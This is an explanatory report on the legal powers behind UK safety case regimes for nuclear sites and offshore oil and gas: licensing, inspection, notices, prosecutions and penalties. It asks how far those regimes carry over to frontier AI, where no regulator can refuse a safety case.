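# The statutory powers behind UK safety case regimes and their absence for frontier AI

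## What a safety case is and which legal powers can stand behind one

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear sites, offshore oil and gas installations and railways must make such an argument, under various legal names, and satisfy a regulator with it before they may operate. More recently, researchers, governments and AI developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

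*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants to run an offshore gas platform. One objective might be that a fire in the processing area will not kill anybody in the living quarters. The scope would be this platform, at stated gas pressures, with no more than eighty people aboard. The argument might be that detectors will pick up a leak within seconds, valves will then cut off the gas within thirty seconds, and the fire wall will hold for longer than the remaining gas can burn. The evidence would be test records for the detectors and valves, a certificate for the wall and a calculation of the burning time. If the valves turn out to need ninety seconds, a reader can see which step of the argument fails and which conclusion it undermines.

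The company that runs the platform writes the case. Lawyers and regulators call this company the duty holder, meaning the company or person legally required to control a risk. Someone who did not write the case then reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether the activity goes ahead. Buhl and colleagues point out that one body sometimes does both jobs, and in the industrial regimes that body is the regulator. Where a company uses safety cases only for its own purposes, an internal team can review them, and senior management decides.

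A safety case has to show that a system's risk is acceptable, whereas a compliance checklist shows only that set rules were followed. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Before safety cases spread, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that they were safe by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow every rule without ever examining the safety of its system as a whole. Much of modern health and safety law also sets a goal and lets the duty holder decide how to meet it, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2020), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites.

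This freedom makes review less reliable, because an inspector can check a design rule by measurement but has to judge an argument, and may judge it wrongly. Buhl and colleagues accept that an inadequate safety case may sometimes pass review, and they report several critics' complaint that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Much therefore depends on the reviewer, particularly on what the reviewer can do after finding an argument weak.

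In nuclear power, offshore installations and rail, an operator cannot lawfully proceed if the reviewer rejects its safety case. For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues discuss one much weaker option, in which developers would have to submit safety cases to a regulator with no formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. They see this as a possible interim measure that would let officials practise reviewing, with enforcement powers added later if evidence of serious risk called for them. Britain has not gone even that far, since its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with developers. Writing a safety case may still help a company, for instance by exposing gaps in its reasoning, but it is far from clear how much of the experience from other industries carries over when nobody can refuse a safety case or punish a developer for a false one.

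### Five kinds of legal power

"Enforcement" is too loose a word for that question because it covers powers that a regulator may hold separately. A regulator may be able to fine a company but not stop its operations, or to stop them without having any right to inspect them. This section therefore distinguishes five kinds of power.

1. Permission that a regulator can refuse or revoke. In a permissioning regime the activity is unlawful until the regulator has licensed, certified or accepted it. Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that a safety case meets the legal requirements. Revocation is the withdrawal of a licence or certificate, after which the activity may not lawfully continue.
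2. Orders to improve or to stop. The regulator can intervene in an activity already under way, without waiting for the permission to come up for review and without first going to court.
3. Powers to enter, test and demand information. The regulator can compare the safety case with the plant, the records and the people.
4. Criminal liability of the company. A court can convict and fine the duty holder for creating a risk, for defying an order or for misleading the regulator.
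5. Criminal liability of individuals. A court can convict a director or manager personally and, in serious cases, send that person to prison.

These powers take effect at different times. On the Norfolk platform, the need for permission gives the company a reason to write a convincing case before any gas flows, and an inspector's right to time the valves gives it a reason to make that case accurate. If the valves slow down five years later, an order can shut the platform the same day, whereas a prosecution may take years and mostly influences how companies behave in future.

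The powers also depend on each other. A regulator that can refuse permission but cannot inspect has to rely on what the applicant tells it. If it can inspect but cannot give orders, it can find the slow valves but can only ask the operator to fix them. ONR states that there is no hierarchy among its powers, which range from advice to court proceedings, and this seems the right way to read the list.

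### The 1974 Act: duties and enforcers

In Britain, four of the five kinds of power come largely from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers nearly all work in Great Britain, or from close copies of it. The Act does not generally require employers to get a regulator's permission to operate, so each industrial regime takes the fifth power, permission, from separate legislation. The nuclear licence, for example, is based on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. What follows describes the main provisions of the 1974 Act as they stand in 2026.

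The Act begins with broad duties that are not limited to listed industries. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. That includes safe plant, safe systems of work, training, supervision and a written safety policy. Section 3 extends the protection to others whom the employer's activities may affect, such as passengers, neighbours or visiting contractors. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the employer must take an available precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

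These duties apply to a bakery as much as to a reactor operator, and neither section mentions safety cases. The operator of the Norfolk platform would break the law by exposing its crew to an avoidable risk of fire, whether it had no safety case or one the regulator had accepted. The safety case is an additional obligation, and having one does not discharge the duty.

Three bodies enforce the Act in the industries at issue here. Section 18 gives the general task of enforcement to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose remit includes offshore safety. Since April 2014 the same section has made ONR responsible for enforcement on nuclear sites. Regulations make the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) responsible for enforcement on the railways. Unlike most other bodies that enforce the Act, ORR does not have to follow HSE's guidance when doing so. Each regulator has its own industry and its own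 permissioning law, but all three use the Act's enforcement provisions. Parliament and ministers have also extended those provisions to other legislation by reference. The offshore safety case regulations of 2015, for instance, apply the Act's sections on inspectors, notices, appeals and offences.

### Inspectors and notices

Under section 20, an inspector can enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous, and can bring a police officer if serious obstruction seems likely. The inspector can take measurements, photographs and samples, and order people to leave part of the site undisturbed. The inspector can also have a dangerous article dismantled or tested, or take it away, for example to keep it as evidence. These powers let the regulator check a safety case against what it describes.

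The powers to question people and obtain documents matter at least as much. An inspector can require anyone who seems likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The duty holder must produce the documents that safety law requires it to keep, and any others that the inspector needs to see for the investigation. The regulator can therefore look beyond the safety case that the company submitted and ask for test results that the company left out.

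The section does not require anyone to hand over a document covered by legal professional privilege. A compelled answer is not admissible in evidence against the person who gave it or that person's spouse or civil partner, but this protection does not mention the employer. The section's wording is also markedly physical, with many references to premises, articles and substances, as one would expect of a law from 1974.

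An inspector who finds something wrong can issue two kinds of order under the Act. An improvement notice, under section 21, requires the duty holder to put right a breach of the law by a set date. The inspector must believe that the duty holder is breaking a provision of safety law, or has broken one and will probably continue to, and must name the provision and give reasons. A prohibition notice, under section 22, forbids an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury, and a risk to property alone is not enough. The inspector does not need to find a breach. The notice can take effect immediately, and it can also cover an activity that has not yet begun but is likely to.

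An inspector can serve an improvement or prohibition notice based on their own opinion, without a court's approval. Under section 24, the recipient can appeal to an employment tribunal, which may cancel, confirm or change the notice. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the case is over, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the appellant asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees. That suspension starts only when the tribunal directs it.

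Suppose the inspector issues an improvement notice ordering the operator to replace the slow valves within three months, and the operator appeals. The platform goes on producing gas with the old valves until the appeal ends, and the crew bears the risk of the delay. Suppose instead that the inspector believes a fire could now kill people in the living quarters and issues a prohibition notice that stops production at once. The operator then loses money every day until it fixes the valves or persuades the tribunal. This gives it a strong incentive to settle the matter quickly, but only where the danger is grave.

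HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *Improvement and prohibition notices*, says that the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution and that inspectors should treat the evidence accordingly. ONR adds that prosecutors may use both the notice and ONR's written advice in court.

### Offences, false statements and the burden of proof

Under section 33, a company commits a criminal offence if it fails in its duties under sections 2 and 3, breaches safety regulations or the conditions of a licence granted under those regulations, or disobeys a notice or an inspector's requirement. Intentionally obstructing an inspector is also an offence.

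Two further offences deal directly with dishonesty. The first is knowingly or recklessly making a false statement, either when supplying information that safety law requires or in order to obtain a document under that law, such as a certificate. The second is deliberately making a false entry in a document that safety law requires somebody to keep, serve or give. A manager who wrote "thirty seconds" in the platform's safety case, knowing that the valves had taken ninety in every test, could clearly be prosecuted.

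These offences are narrow. An engineer who honestly and with reasonable care believes the thirty-second figure commits neither, even if the rest of the argument is weak. The regulator can respond to bad reasoning by refusing permission, and a court can deal with it under the general duties if it has put people at risk. More important for frontier AI, both offences depend on a legal requirement or on an application for a legal document. If a company writes a safety case voluntarily, and no safety law requires one, a false sentence in it is not an offence under section 33. Fraud law might still apply in some circumstances, but it requires proof of different things, and no inspector enforces it.

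The burden of proof also favours the regulator. In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence. Under section 40, a company charged with failing to do something so far as was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecution still has to show that the company exposed people to a risk, but it does not have to show which precaution the company should have taken or that the company could have afforded it.

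In February 1975 the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to amend the section and put the burden of proof on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused in a written answer, saying that defendants in such cases would already have considered, as part of their statutory duty, what means were practicable to protect other people (Hansard 1975). His argument is good, and it fits safety cases especially well, because a company that has written an honest safety case has already done this thinking and recorded it. In effect, the company has to give the same justification when it applies for permission and when it defends itself in court. But if the safety case lists a cheap precaution that the company never took, the defence will find it hard to explain why that precaution was not practicable.

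### Penalties for companies and for individuals

Under Schedule 3A of the Act, breaching the general duties, disobeying a notice and making a false statement each carry a maximum sentence in the Crown Court of two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both. Magistrates can also try these offences, with shorter prison terms. In England and Wales, the £20,000 cap on their fines has not applied since March 2015.

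The fine has no upper limit, so estimating what a company will actually pay requires the Sentencing Council's guideline on health and safety offences, which took effect in England and Wales in February 2016. The court first grades the company's culpability. The top grade, very high, means a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law. The court then grades the harm. At this stage it considers the harm the offence risked, even if nobody was hurt, and the gravest category combines a high likelihood of harm with the possibility of death or comparably severe injury. Finally, the court looks at turnover, and treats a company with £50 million a year or more as large.

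Suppose the Norfolk operator is large in this sense, its managers knew about the valves and kept producing, and a fatal fire was likely. The guideline gives a starting point of £4 million and a range of £2.6 million to £10 million. The court then adjusts the fine for aggravating and mitigating facts, and can cut it by up to a third for an early guilty plea, which would reduce £4 million to about £2.7 million.

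The deterrent effect of such a fine depends on the size of the company. Four million pounds is 8 per cent of a year's turnover for a company that only just counts as large. For one with a turnover of £5 billion, it is 0.08 per cent, and the top of the range is 0.2 per cent. The guideline therefore lets courts go beyond the range when a company's turnover very greatly exceeds the threshold. These regimes also do not rely on fines alone, and a month without permission to produce could easily cost a very large operator more than a fine.

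If somebody dies, prosecutors can also charge the company with corporate manslaughter under a separate 2007 Act. The offence requires that the way the company managed its activities caused the death through a gross breach of a duty of care, and that senior management played a substantial part in that breach. The fine is again unlimited, but only an organisation can commit the offence.

Only individuals can be given the 1974 Act's maximum two-year prison sentence, and section 37, headed *Offences by bodies corporate*, is the main basis for prosecuting them. If a company has committed an offence under safety law, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is also guilty if they consented to it, connived at it, or allowed it to happen through neglect. Prosecutors must first prove the company's offence, but they can then rely on the director's neglect without showing that the director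 wanted the breach or knew about it. A director who signed a platform's safety case without asking whether anybody had tested the valves could risk prosecution.

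## Nuclear sites: licences, directions and prosecutions

Britain has licensed nuclear sites since the early 1960s. The licensing sections of the present law, the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, do not mention safety cases, but licence conditions make them binding. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, and every licence carries conditions that it is a crime to break. Some of these conditions require the operator to write a safety case and stay within the limits it sets.

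### From the Act to the glovebox

Section 1 forbids using a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence in force. The ban also covers other installations that ministers have listed in regulations, such as plants that make fuel from enriched uranium and stores for used fuel. It does not cover reactors that form part of a means of transport, such as a submarine. In England, Wales and Scotland, anyone who operates without a licence faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

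In Great Britain ONR grants the licence. Only a corporate body can hold one, and it cannot transfer it. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, says that ONR looks for a suitable site, an acceptable design and an organisation capable of managing nuclear safety before it grants a licence. ONR does not require the full safety report justifying construction until work is about to start on structures that matter to nuclear safety, which usually means before the first structural concrete. The licence therefore brings the company under ONR's control before the safety case is finished, and ONR examines the case as the project advances. The licence has no expiry date and can last from construction to the final clean-up.

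Section 4 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* requires ONR to attach to each site licence whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. ONR can add, change or remove conditions at any time without going back to Parliament, although it must consider submissions from organisations representing people with duties on the site. Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces.

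Several licence conditions concern safety cases. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires the licensee to review its safety cases periodically, typically every ten years. Other conditions require documents that justify the safety of new construction, commissioning and changes to existing plant. Condition 1 defines "modification" to include an alteration to the safety case, so a licensee must put changes to its safety case through the same kind of controls as changes to the plant.

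Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must identify the limits and conditions necessary for safety. These limits and conditions are the licence's "operating rules", and the licensee must comply with them at all times.

ONR's inspection guide to condition 23 gives the example of workers handling plutonium in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, and the safe amount depends on how the plutonium is arranged and what materials surround it. A worker cannot calculate that amount during a shift, so ONR prefers a rule that workers can check by counting containers, with the calculation left in the safety case. The rule allows only one container of a stated type in a stated glovebox at any time.

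If a worker puts in a second container, the licensee has broken condition 23, whether or not a chain reaction follows. Section 4 makes the licensee guilty of an offence, along with anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach. The maximum penalty is again two years in prison, a fine, or both. Unlike section 37 of the 1974 Act, section 4 does not require prosecutors to show that the person was a director or manager. The company and its staff can therefore be convicted of breaking a rule that comes from one line of the company's own safety case, and that the company had a large part in choosing.

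### Holding, stopping and revoking

The conditions also let ONR control particular decisions. Once ONR approves an operating rule, the licensee cannot change it without further approval. ONR can also require the licensee to get its consent before starting a stage of work. Under condition 21, for example, ONR can require the licensee to submit the safety case for a new plant and forbid operation until ONR consents.

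ONR does not have to do this for every plant. It can choose where to impose these controls, unlike a regulator that must by law formally accept each safety case. ONR also inspects by sampling, so it relies heavily on the licensee's internal scrutiny. Condition 13 requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of its operations. The licensee must send ONR a record of each meeting within 14 days, and if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. Because their objections automatically reach ONR, the committee's members are in a much stronger position than internal reviewers who can only appeal to senior management.

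Condition 31 lets ONR direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period that ONR chooses. The licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart. ONR must use the power reasonably, like any public body, but it does not need to find a breach or, as it would for a prohibition notice, a risk of serious personal injury. It can therefore order the shutdown of a reactor when an inspector has lost confidence in its safety case, even if the reactor does not yet endanger anyone.

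The Act's wording on revocation is equally broad. Section 5 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* allows ONR to revoke a licence "at any time" after consulting the environmental regulator, and it lists no grounds for revocation.

A reactor remains radioactive after its operator loses its licence, so the Act keeps the former licensee responsible for the site until ONR gives written notice that no danger from radiation remains, a new licence replaces the old one, or the Crown takes over a site that no longer needs a licence. During that period, ONR can direct the former licensee to prevent or give warning of harm from radiation. Disobeying such a direction is punishable by up to two years in prison.

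These directions are a poor substitute for a licence. In *The Delicensing Process for Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* (2022), ONR doubts that it could use them to reimpose all 36 conditions, and accepts that it could not use them for ordinary workplace safety. Its 2026 guide describes the resulting control as reduced and less flexible. So revoking a dangerous operator's licence would end the operation but also weaken ONR's control over whatever remained on the site.

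ONR and its predecessors are not known to have revoked a nuclear site licence because of a safety breach. ONR commonly revokes licences for administrative reasons. When a site changes hands or its boundary expands, ONR grants a new licence and revokes the old one at the same time. It also revokes licences at the end of a site's life, usually on the licensee's application. In its standard revocation document, ONR states that no danger from radiation remains, which is the opposite of what it would need to state in a punitive revocation.

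### Notices under the Energy Act 2013

The *Energy Act 2013* established ONR as an independent statutory body and set out its purposes, which include nuclear safety, security and the transport of radioactive material. The Act treats the licensing sections of the 1965 Act as part of the law that ONR enforces. Schedule 8 lets inspectors issue improvement and prohibition notices, which can be appealed. These provisions closely follow those of the 1974 Act.

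Nuclear inspectors can serve notices under either the 1974 Act or the 2013 Act. If a contractor is working on a roof without edge protection, the inspector can use the 1974 Act. If a licensee has let the maintenance of a reactor's cooling pumps lapse, the inspector can serve an improvement notice under the 2013 Act for breach of a licence condition, or use a power in the licence itself. Fire safety has its own legislation and enforcement notices, with appeals to a magistrates' court. The legislation behind a notice therefore gives some indication of the failing, and a combined count of all notices would be a bad measure of how strictly ONR polices safety cases.

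### How ONR chooses among its tools

Inspectors have so many powers available that two of them could easily treat the same failing differently. ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* is meant to prevent this by guiding inspectors' judgement without dictating an answer. Inspectors apply it after they have dealt with any immediate danger, if necessary by stopping the work on the spot.

The inspector first estimates the gap between the existing risk and the risk if the duty holder met the relevant standard. To do this, the inspector grades the consequences, actual or potential, as minor, significant or serious, and the controls as acceptable, weakened or absent. A possible death counts as serious. Serious consequences give a "substantial" risk level if controls are weakened and an "extreme" one if they are absent or inadequate.

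The inspector then asks how clear the standard was. A defined standard leaves the duty holder no choice about how to comply, like the rule that a nuclear safety committee must have at least seven members. An established standard sets a clear outcome but leaves the method open, as most licence conditions do. An interpretive standard rests on examples and accepted practice that nobody may have formally published. The risk level and the type of standard together give a baseline:

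| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power |
| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence power | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
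| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

Suppose an inspector finds that staff often ignore the one-container rule. A chain reaction could kill someone, so the consequences are serious. If other precautions keep an accident possible rather than probable, the risk level is substantial. For an established standard, the baseline response is then an enforcement letter, which sets out the breach and asks for improvement. The licensee can ignore the letter without committing a further offence. If the other precautions have failed too and an accident is probable, the baseline rises to a notice or the use of a licence power, and the inspector should consider prosecution.

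It seems fair to punish a company less readily for missing a standard that nobody had made clear. But this means that enforcement starts at a lower level where knowledge is least settled. A regulator of frontier AI that adopted this table would often have to use the right-hand column, because the field has few agreed standards.

Duty holder factors, which reflect what the inspector knows of the company and its conduct, can then raise the response above the baseline but never lower it. Strategic factors, such as the public interest or the effect on other sites, can raise or lower it. For instance, a delay at one plant might leave hazardous material in a worse building elsewhere for longer. The head of regulation, a senior manager, makes the final decision and must justify in writing any departure from the inspector's recommendation or any response below the baseline. A separate reviewer checks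 the justification.

In England and Wales, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can prosecute only if it has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and considers a prosecution to be in the public interest. In Scotland, the procurator fiscal, the public prosecutor, decides whether to prosecute. ONR normally expects to prosecute, or to recommend prosecution, where a breach has caused a death, a company has shown reckless disregard or disobeyed a notice, or someone has wilfully supplied false information about a significant risk. It cannot prosecute Crown bodies such as the Ministry of Defence and can only censure them formally.

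The model leaves out the important decision of whether to grant permission. ONR excludes it because a company still waiting for permission is not yet carrying out the activity, so the proposal has not exposed anyone to risk. The regulator can therefore refuse permission without proving a breach, working out a risk gap or persuading a court.

### What ONR and the courts have done

Several of the main prosecutions concern Sellafield, the large site in Cumbria that reprocessed used fuel and still stores much of Britain's nuclear waste. The one most closely related to safety cases followed a leak at the site's THORP reprocessing plant. In April 2005 staff discovered that about 83 cubic metres of used fuel dissolved in acid had escaped from a broken pipe into a sealed concrete cell. The leak had gone unnoticed for months, although instrument readings had shown signs of it. The liquid stayed inside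 the cell and injured nobody. In October 2006 Carlisle Crown Court fined the operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield Ltd, £500,000.

The company had pleaded guilty to breaking three licence conditions, which required it to follow operating instructions, keep safety equipment in working order, and contain and detect leaks. A safety case for such a plant depends on all three. Prosecutors understandably relied on these breaches rather than charging that the safety case was badly argued, because it is far easier to prove that an alarm did not work than that a chain of reasoning was inadequate.

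The 2024 cyber security case is a closer parallel to software. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, a site's security arrangements must conform to a plan that ONR has assessed and approved. Sellafield Ltd admitted three offences committed between 2019 and 2023, including failures to protect sensitive nuclear information on its network and to arrange the annual security checks that its plan required. In October 2024 Westminster Magistrates' Court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253 in costs, although ONR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The plan was a security plan and not a safety case, but the legal mechanism is much the same. The company made commitments in a document, the regulator approved them, and failing to keep them was a crime.

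Other convictions had less to do with safety cases. In June 2013 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £700,000 for sending bags of radioactive waste to a landfill site that had no permit for them. ONR and the Environment Agency brought the case jointly. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine the following January and it amounted to little more than a week of the company's profit. In April 2019 the company was fined £380,000 after plutonium contaminated a worker at a glovebox in February 2017. Although the accident was nuclear, the charge was a breach of the general duty to employees under section 2 of the 1974 Act. AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had an electrical incident of a kind that could happen in any factory, and in November 2018 it received the largest of these fines, £1 million.

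More recently, ONR has brought criminal charges and served fire notices at Hinkley Point C, the power station that EDF is building in Somerset. The station has yet to start generating, so neither concerns the running of a reactor. ONR has also served notices on EDF at two older stations, Hartlepool and Hunterston B.

The best example of a safety case stopping a plant came earlier, at Hunterston B on the Scottish coast. Its reactor cores were made of graphite bricks, which crack with age, and the safety case limited the number of cracks. EDF took Reactor 3 offline for inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks than the case allowed. It had to make a new argument that the control rods would still enter a core with more cracks, even in an earthquake. ONR did not permit a restart until August 2020, and then only for about six months.

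No court fined EDF for those cracks. But the reactor could produce roughly 480 megawatts, so at an assumed price of £45 per megawatt-hour, each day offline cost more than £500,000 in lost sales. That daily loss was about equal to the THORP fine, and it continued for more than two years. EDF might well have kept the reactor shut for some of that time anyway, since it also had to satisfy its own engineers. Even so, the need for permission put far more money at stake than any prosecution in ONR's record.

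### What an unused power can still do

Nobody has revoked a licence for a safety breach, and at Sellafield revocation is almost no credible threat, as the site's managers surely know. The site holds waste that somebody must look after for decades, the operator belongs to the state, and closing the site would increase the danger. Fines are also a weak threat there, because the company runs largely on public money and a fine moves some of that money from one part of the state to another.

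A commercial power station is different because its owner has income from electricity sales to lose. But ONR would hardly need to revoke the licence there either. It can refuse consent for a restart or direct a shutdown, which would take away most of the same income while keeping all 36 licence conditions in force. Having these better options is probably one reason ONR doesn't use revocation.

The power to revoke a licence still gives the regulator the final say, because a licensee that refused to cooperate altogether could eventually lose the right to operate. Both sides know this when they negotiate over smaller matters. It is hard to tell from the record how much this improves behaviour, since a regulator may have few severe cases either because its licensees behave well or because it is reluctant to act. Studies of deterrence in other industries, discussed later, offer better evidence.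 The Hunterston case supports the narrower conclusion that the power to withhold permission can change what a company does without anyone going to court.

### Proposals for change

The government is now reconsidering the system. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review led by the economist John Fingleton, published 47 recommendations. It argued that fragmented and overcautious regulation had made nuclear projects slow and expensive. Its leading proposal was a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would take final decisions now spread across several bodies. It also called for clearer guidance on how much risk is tolerable and when a further precaution costs too much. ONR acknowledged in April 2026 that the government's response might significantly change the regulation of new nuclear projects. In May the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill.

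If the bill follows the Taskforce, it will mainly change who uses the powers described here and how cautiously. A commission could take over the decision to grant or refuse permission, and a more generous view of tolerable risk would let more safety cases through. Parliament could make both changes and still keep the site licence and the offence of breaking its conditions. The case for reform is that caution can stop the construction of nuclear power stations that would prevent pollution. But a body under pressure to speed up construction may find it harder to keep a reactor idle for two years over cracks in its graphite.

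A licensee can currently surrender its licence without ONR's agreement once it has stopped using the site for anything that needs a licence. A provision in the Energy Act 2023 should remove this right, but it had not come into force as of April 2026.

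## Offshore oil and gas: no operation without an accepted safety case

Nuclear operators write safety cases because their licence conditions require it. Regulations impose the duty directly on offshore operators, and an operator that starts production without an accepted safety case commits a criminal offence. The rules were introduced after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea.

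### Piper Alpha and the change of regulator

On the evening of 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental Petroleum operated north-east of Aberdeen. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve.

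At the time, British law did not require an operator to persuade a regulator that its platform as a whole was safe to run. The 1974 Act had already applied offshore since 1977, and Department of Energy inspectors could serve notices and report companies for prosecution. An installation also needed a certificate that its structure and equipment were sound.

In 1988 the regulator had most of the powers in the 1974 Act but very little ability to use them. The Department's inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) quotes Cullen's finding that these inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". They had missed obvious deficiencies. Cullen partly blamed long-standing staff shortages and poor guidance, but he also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever show how well an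 operator managed safety.

Cullen recommended transferring responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The Department sponsored the oil industry within government, so the officials policing safety belonged to a body that wanted oil produced quickly. HSE had no such interest, and it already assessed major hazards at onshore chemical plants. The government made the transfer, and the industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, according to *Deepwater aftermath*, by the consultancy Risktec. The first offshore safety case regulations came into force in 1993, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation.

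Prosecutors never charged Occidental over the disaster, although Cullen had strongly criticised its safety management. Earlier in 1988 the company had pleaded guilty to a safety offence over a contractor's death on the same platform in September 1987, but the conviction did not lead it to correct its procedures.

### From submission to acceptance

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The duty holder is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. HSE regulates offshore oil and gas jointly with the Secretary of State, whose department covers environmental harm. HSE acts alone for installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen.

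The regulator's involvement begins at the design stage. Regulation 15 requires the operator to send a design notification early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. Regulation 17 then requires the operator of a production platform to submit a safety case at least six months before operation begins. Operation begins with the first drilling that might release oil or gas, or when any comes aboard. Regulation 18 requires the owner of a mobile rig to submit a safety case at least three months before moving the rig into position. The regulator can shorten either notice period.

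Under regulation 16, the duty holder must show in its safety case that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and taken or planned suitable measures. It must also show that its management system will keep it within the law and that it has adequate arrangements for audits. Separately, regulation 9 requires an independent verifier to examine the equipment on which safety depends, which would include the shut-off valves on the gas platform described earlier.

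HSE explains how it judges safety cases in a circular for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. The circular covers the regulations in force before 2015, so its regulation numbers are out of date (those given here are current), but the duties discussed here have close counterparts in the current text. According to the circular, acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and does not mean that the installation is safe. The circular also says that "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove", and that inspectors should exercise judgement rather than scrutinise every detail.

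A demonstration is deficient if the management system is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law, if the hazard and risk assessment has gaps serious enough to invalidate the decisions based on it, or if the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. The regulator may still accept a safety case despite evidence that the company is breaking safety law, provided the case contains a plan to correct each failure.

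HSE accepts a safety case on the basis of the document and any clarifications, without verifying it against the installation. If the document gives a closing time of thirty seconds for the valves, HSE can accept it before any of its inspectors has timed them. HSE presumably accepted a safety case for a flawed design with Shell's new Penguins production vessel, which could not lawfully have started without an accepted one. In April 2025, less than three months after starting up, the vessel released 95.3 kg of gas, and HSE's inspectors later identified "unsuitable plant design". Shell had received a warning about the design more than six years before the release, as The Chemical Engineer reported in *Shell advised to change 'unsuitable' North Sea platform design* (2026).

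An offshore installation cannot start operating unless the regulator accepts its safety case. Under regulation 25, the regulator can ask for more information and changes before it decides, so duty holders probably revise and resubmit most weak safety cases. Regulation 26 gives the regulator a stronger power. Once it notifies the duty holder that the proposed measures against major accidents fall short of the law, the duty holder must not operate the installation until the regulator changes its assessment.

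Operating without acceptance is an offence even if nothing leaks, and regulation 40 sets the same maximum Crown Court penalty as the 1974 Act does. Regulation 36 extends that Act's prohibition notices so that the environmental department's inspectors can serve them when there is a risk of serious pollution.

### Keeping to the accepted case

Once a safety case is accepted, regulation 28 requires the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. If a platform's safety case says that technicians test the valves every six months and they skip a test, the duty holder has committed an offence. It has a defence if following the procedure would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. It also has a defence if it can show that somebody else's failure to cooperate caused the breach and that it took every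 reasonable precaution itself.

The safety case has no expiry date, but the duty holder must review it thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary (regulation 23). A revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it (regulation 24). An operator that wants to run the platform at a higher gas pressure, for example, must normally submit the revised safety case three months ahead. HSE's circular allows the duty holder to begin building a major modification before acceptance, but using the modified plant without acceptance would break the duty to follow the existing case.

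The regulator can also reopen a safety case on its own initiative. Regulation 25 allows it to direct the duty holder to submit revisions, giving reasons and at least 28 days to comply. If it does not accept what the duty holder submits, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. Read literally, this power to suspend applies only when the duty holder has submitted something. However, a duty holder that ignored the direction would commit an offence, and the regulator could probably still use regulation 26 to stop the operation if the existing measures were inadequate.

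Regulation 37 allows appeals against nearly all these decisions, including refusals, directions and suspensions. The appeal goes to the Secretary of State, who is also one of the two members of the oil and gas regulator. The decision stays in force until the appeal ends so, unlike with an improvement notice, an operator cannot gain time by appealing.

### Missing, weak and ignored safety cases

Under HSE's circular, inspectors who find an installation operating without an accepted safety case should normally start with an improvement notice, but also consider prosecution. This seems lenient for a breach of the regime's central rule, although inspectors can still serve a prohibition notice if the danger is serious enough. A late or incomplete submission is not an offence, but the company has to wait longer before it can operate.

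HSE handles a weak safety case by deciding whether to accept it. In the circular, HSE tells inspectors not to use the enforcement tables to decide the outcome of an assessment, much as ONR keeps permission decisions out of its enforcement model. A company with a poor argument therefore has to start operating later. HSE is stricter about verification and instructs inspectors to take enforcement action over significant deficiencies, such as safety-critical equipment missing from the list or a verifier who is not independent.

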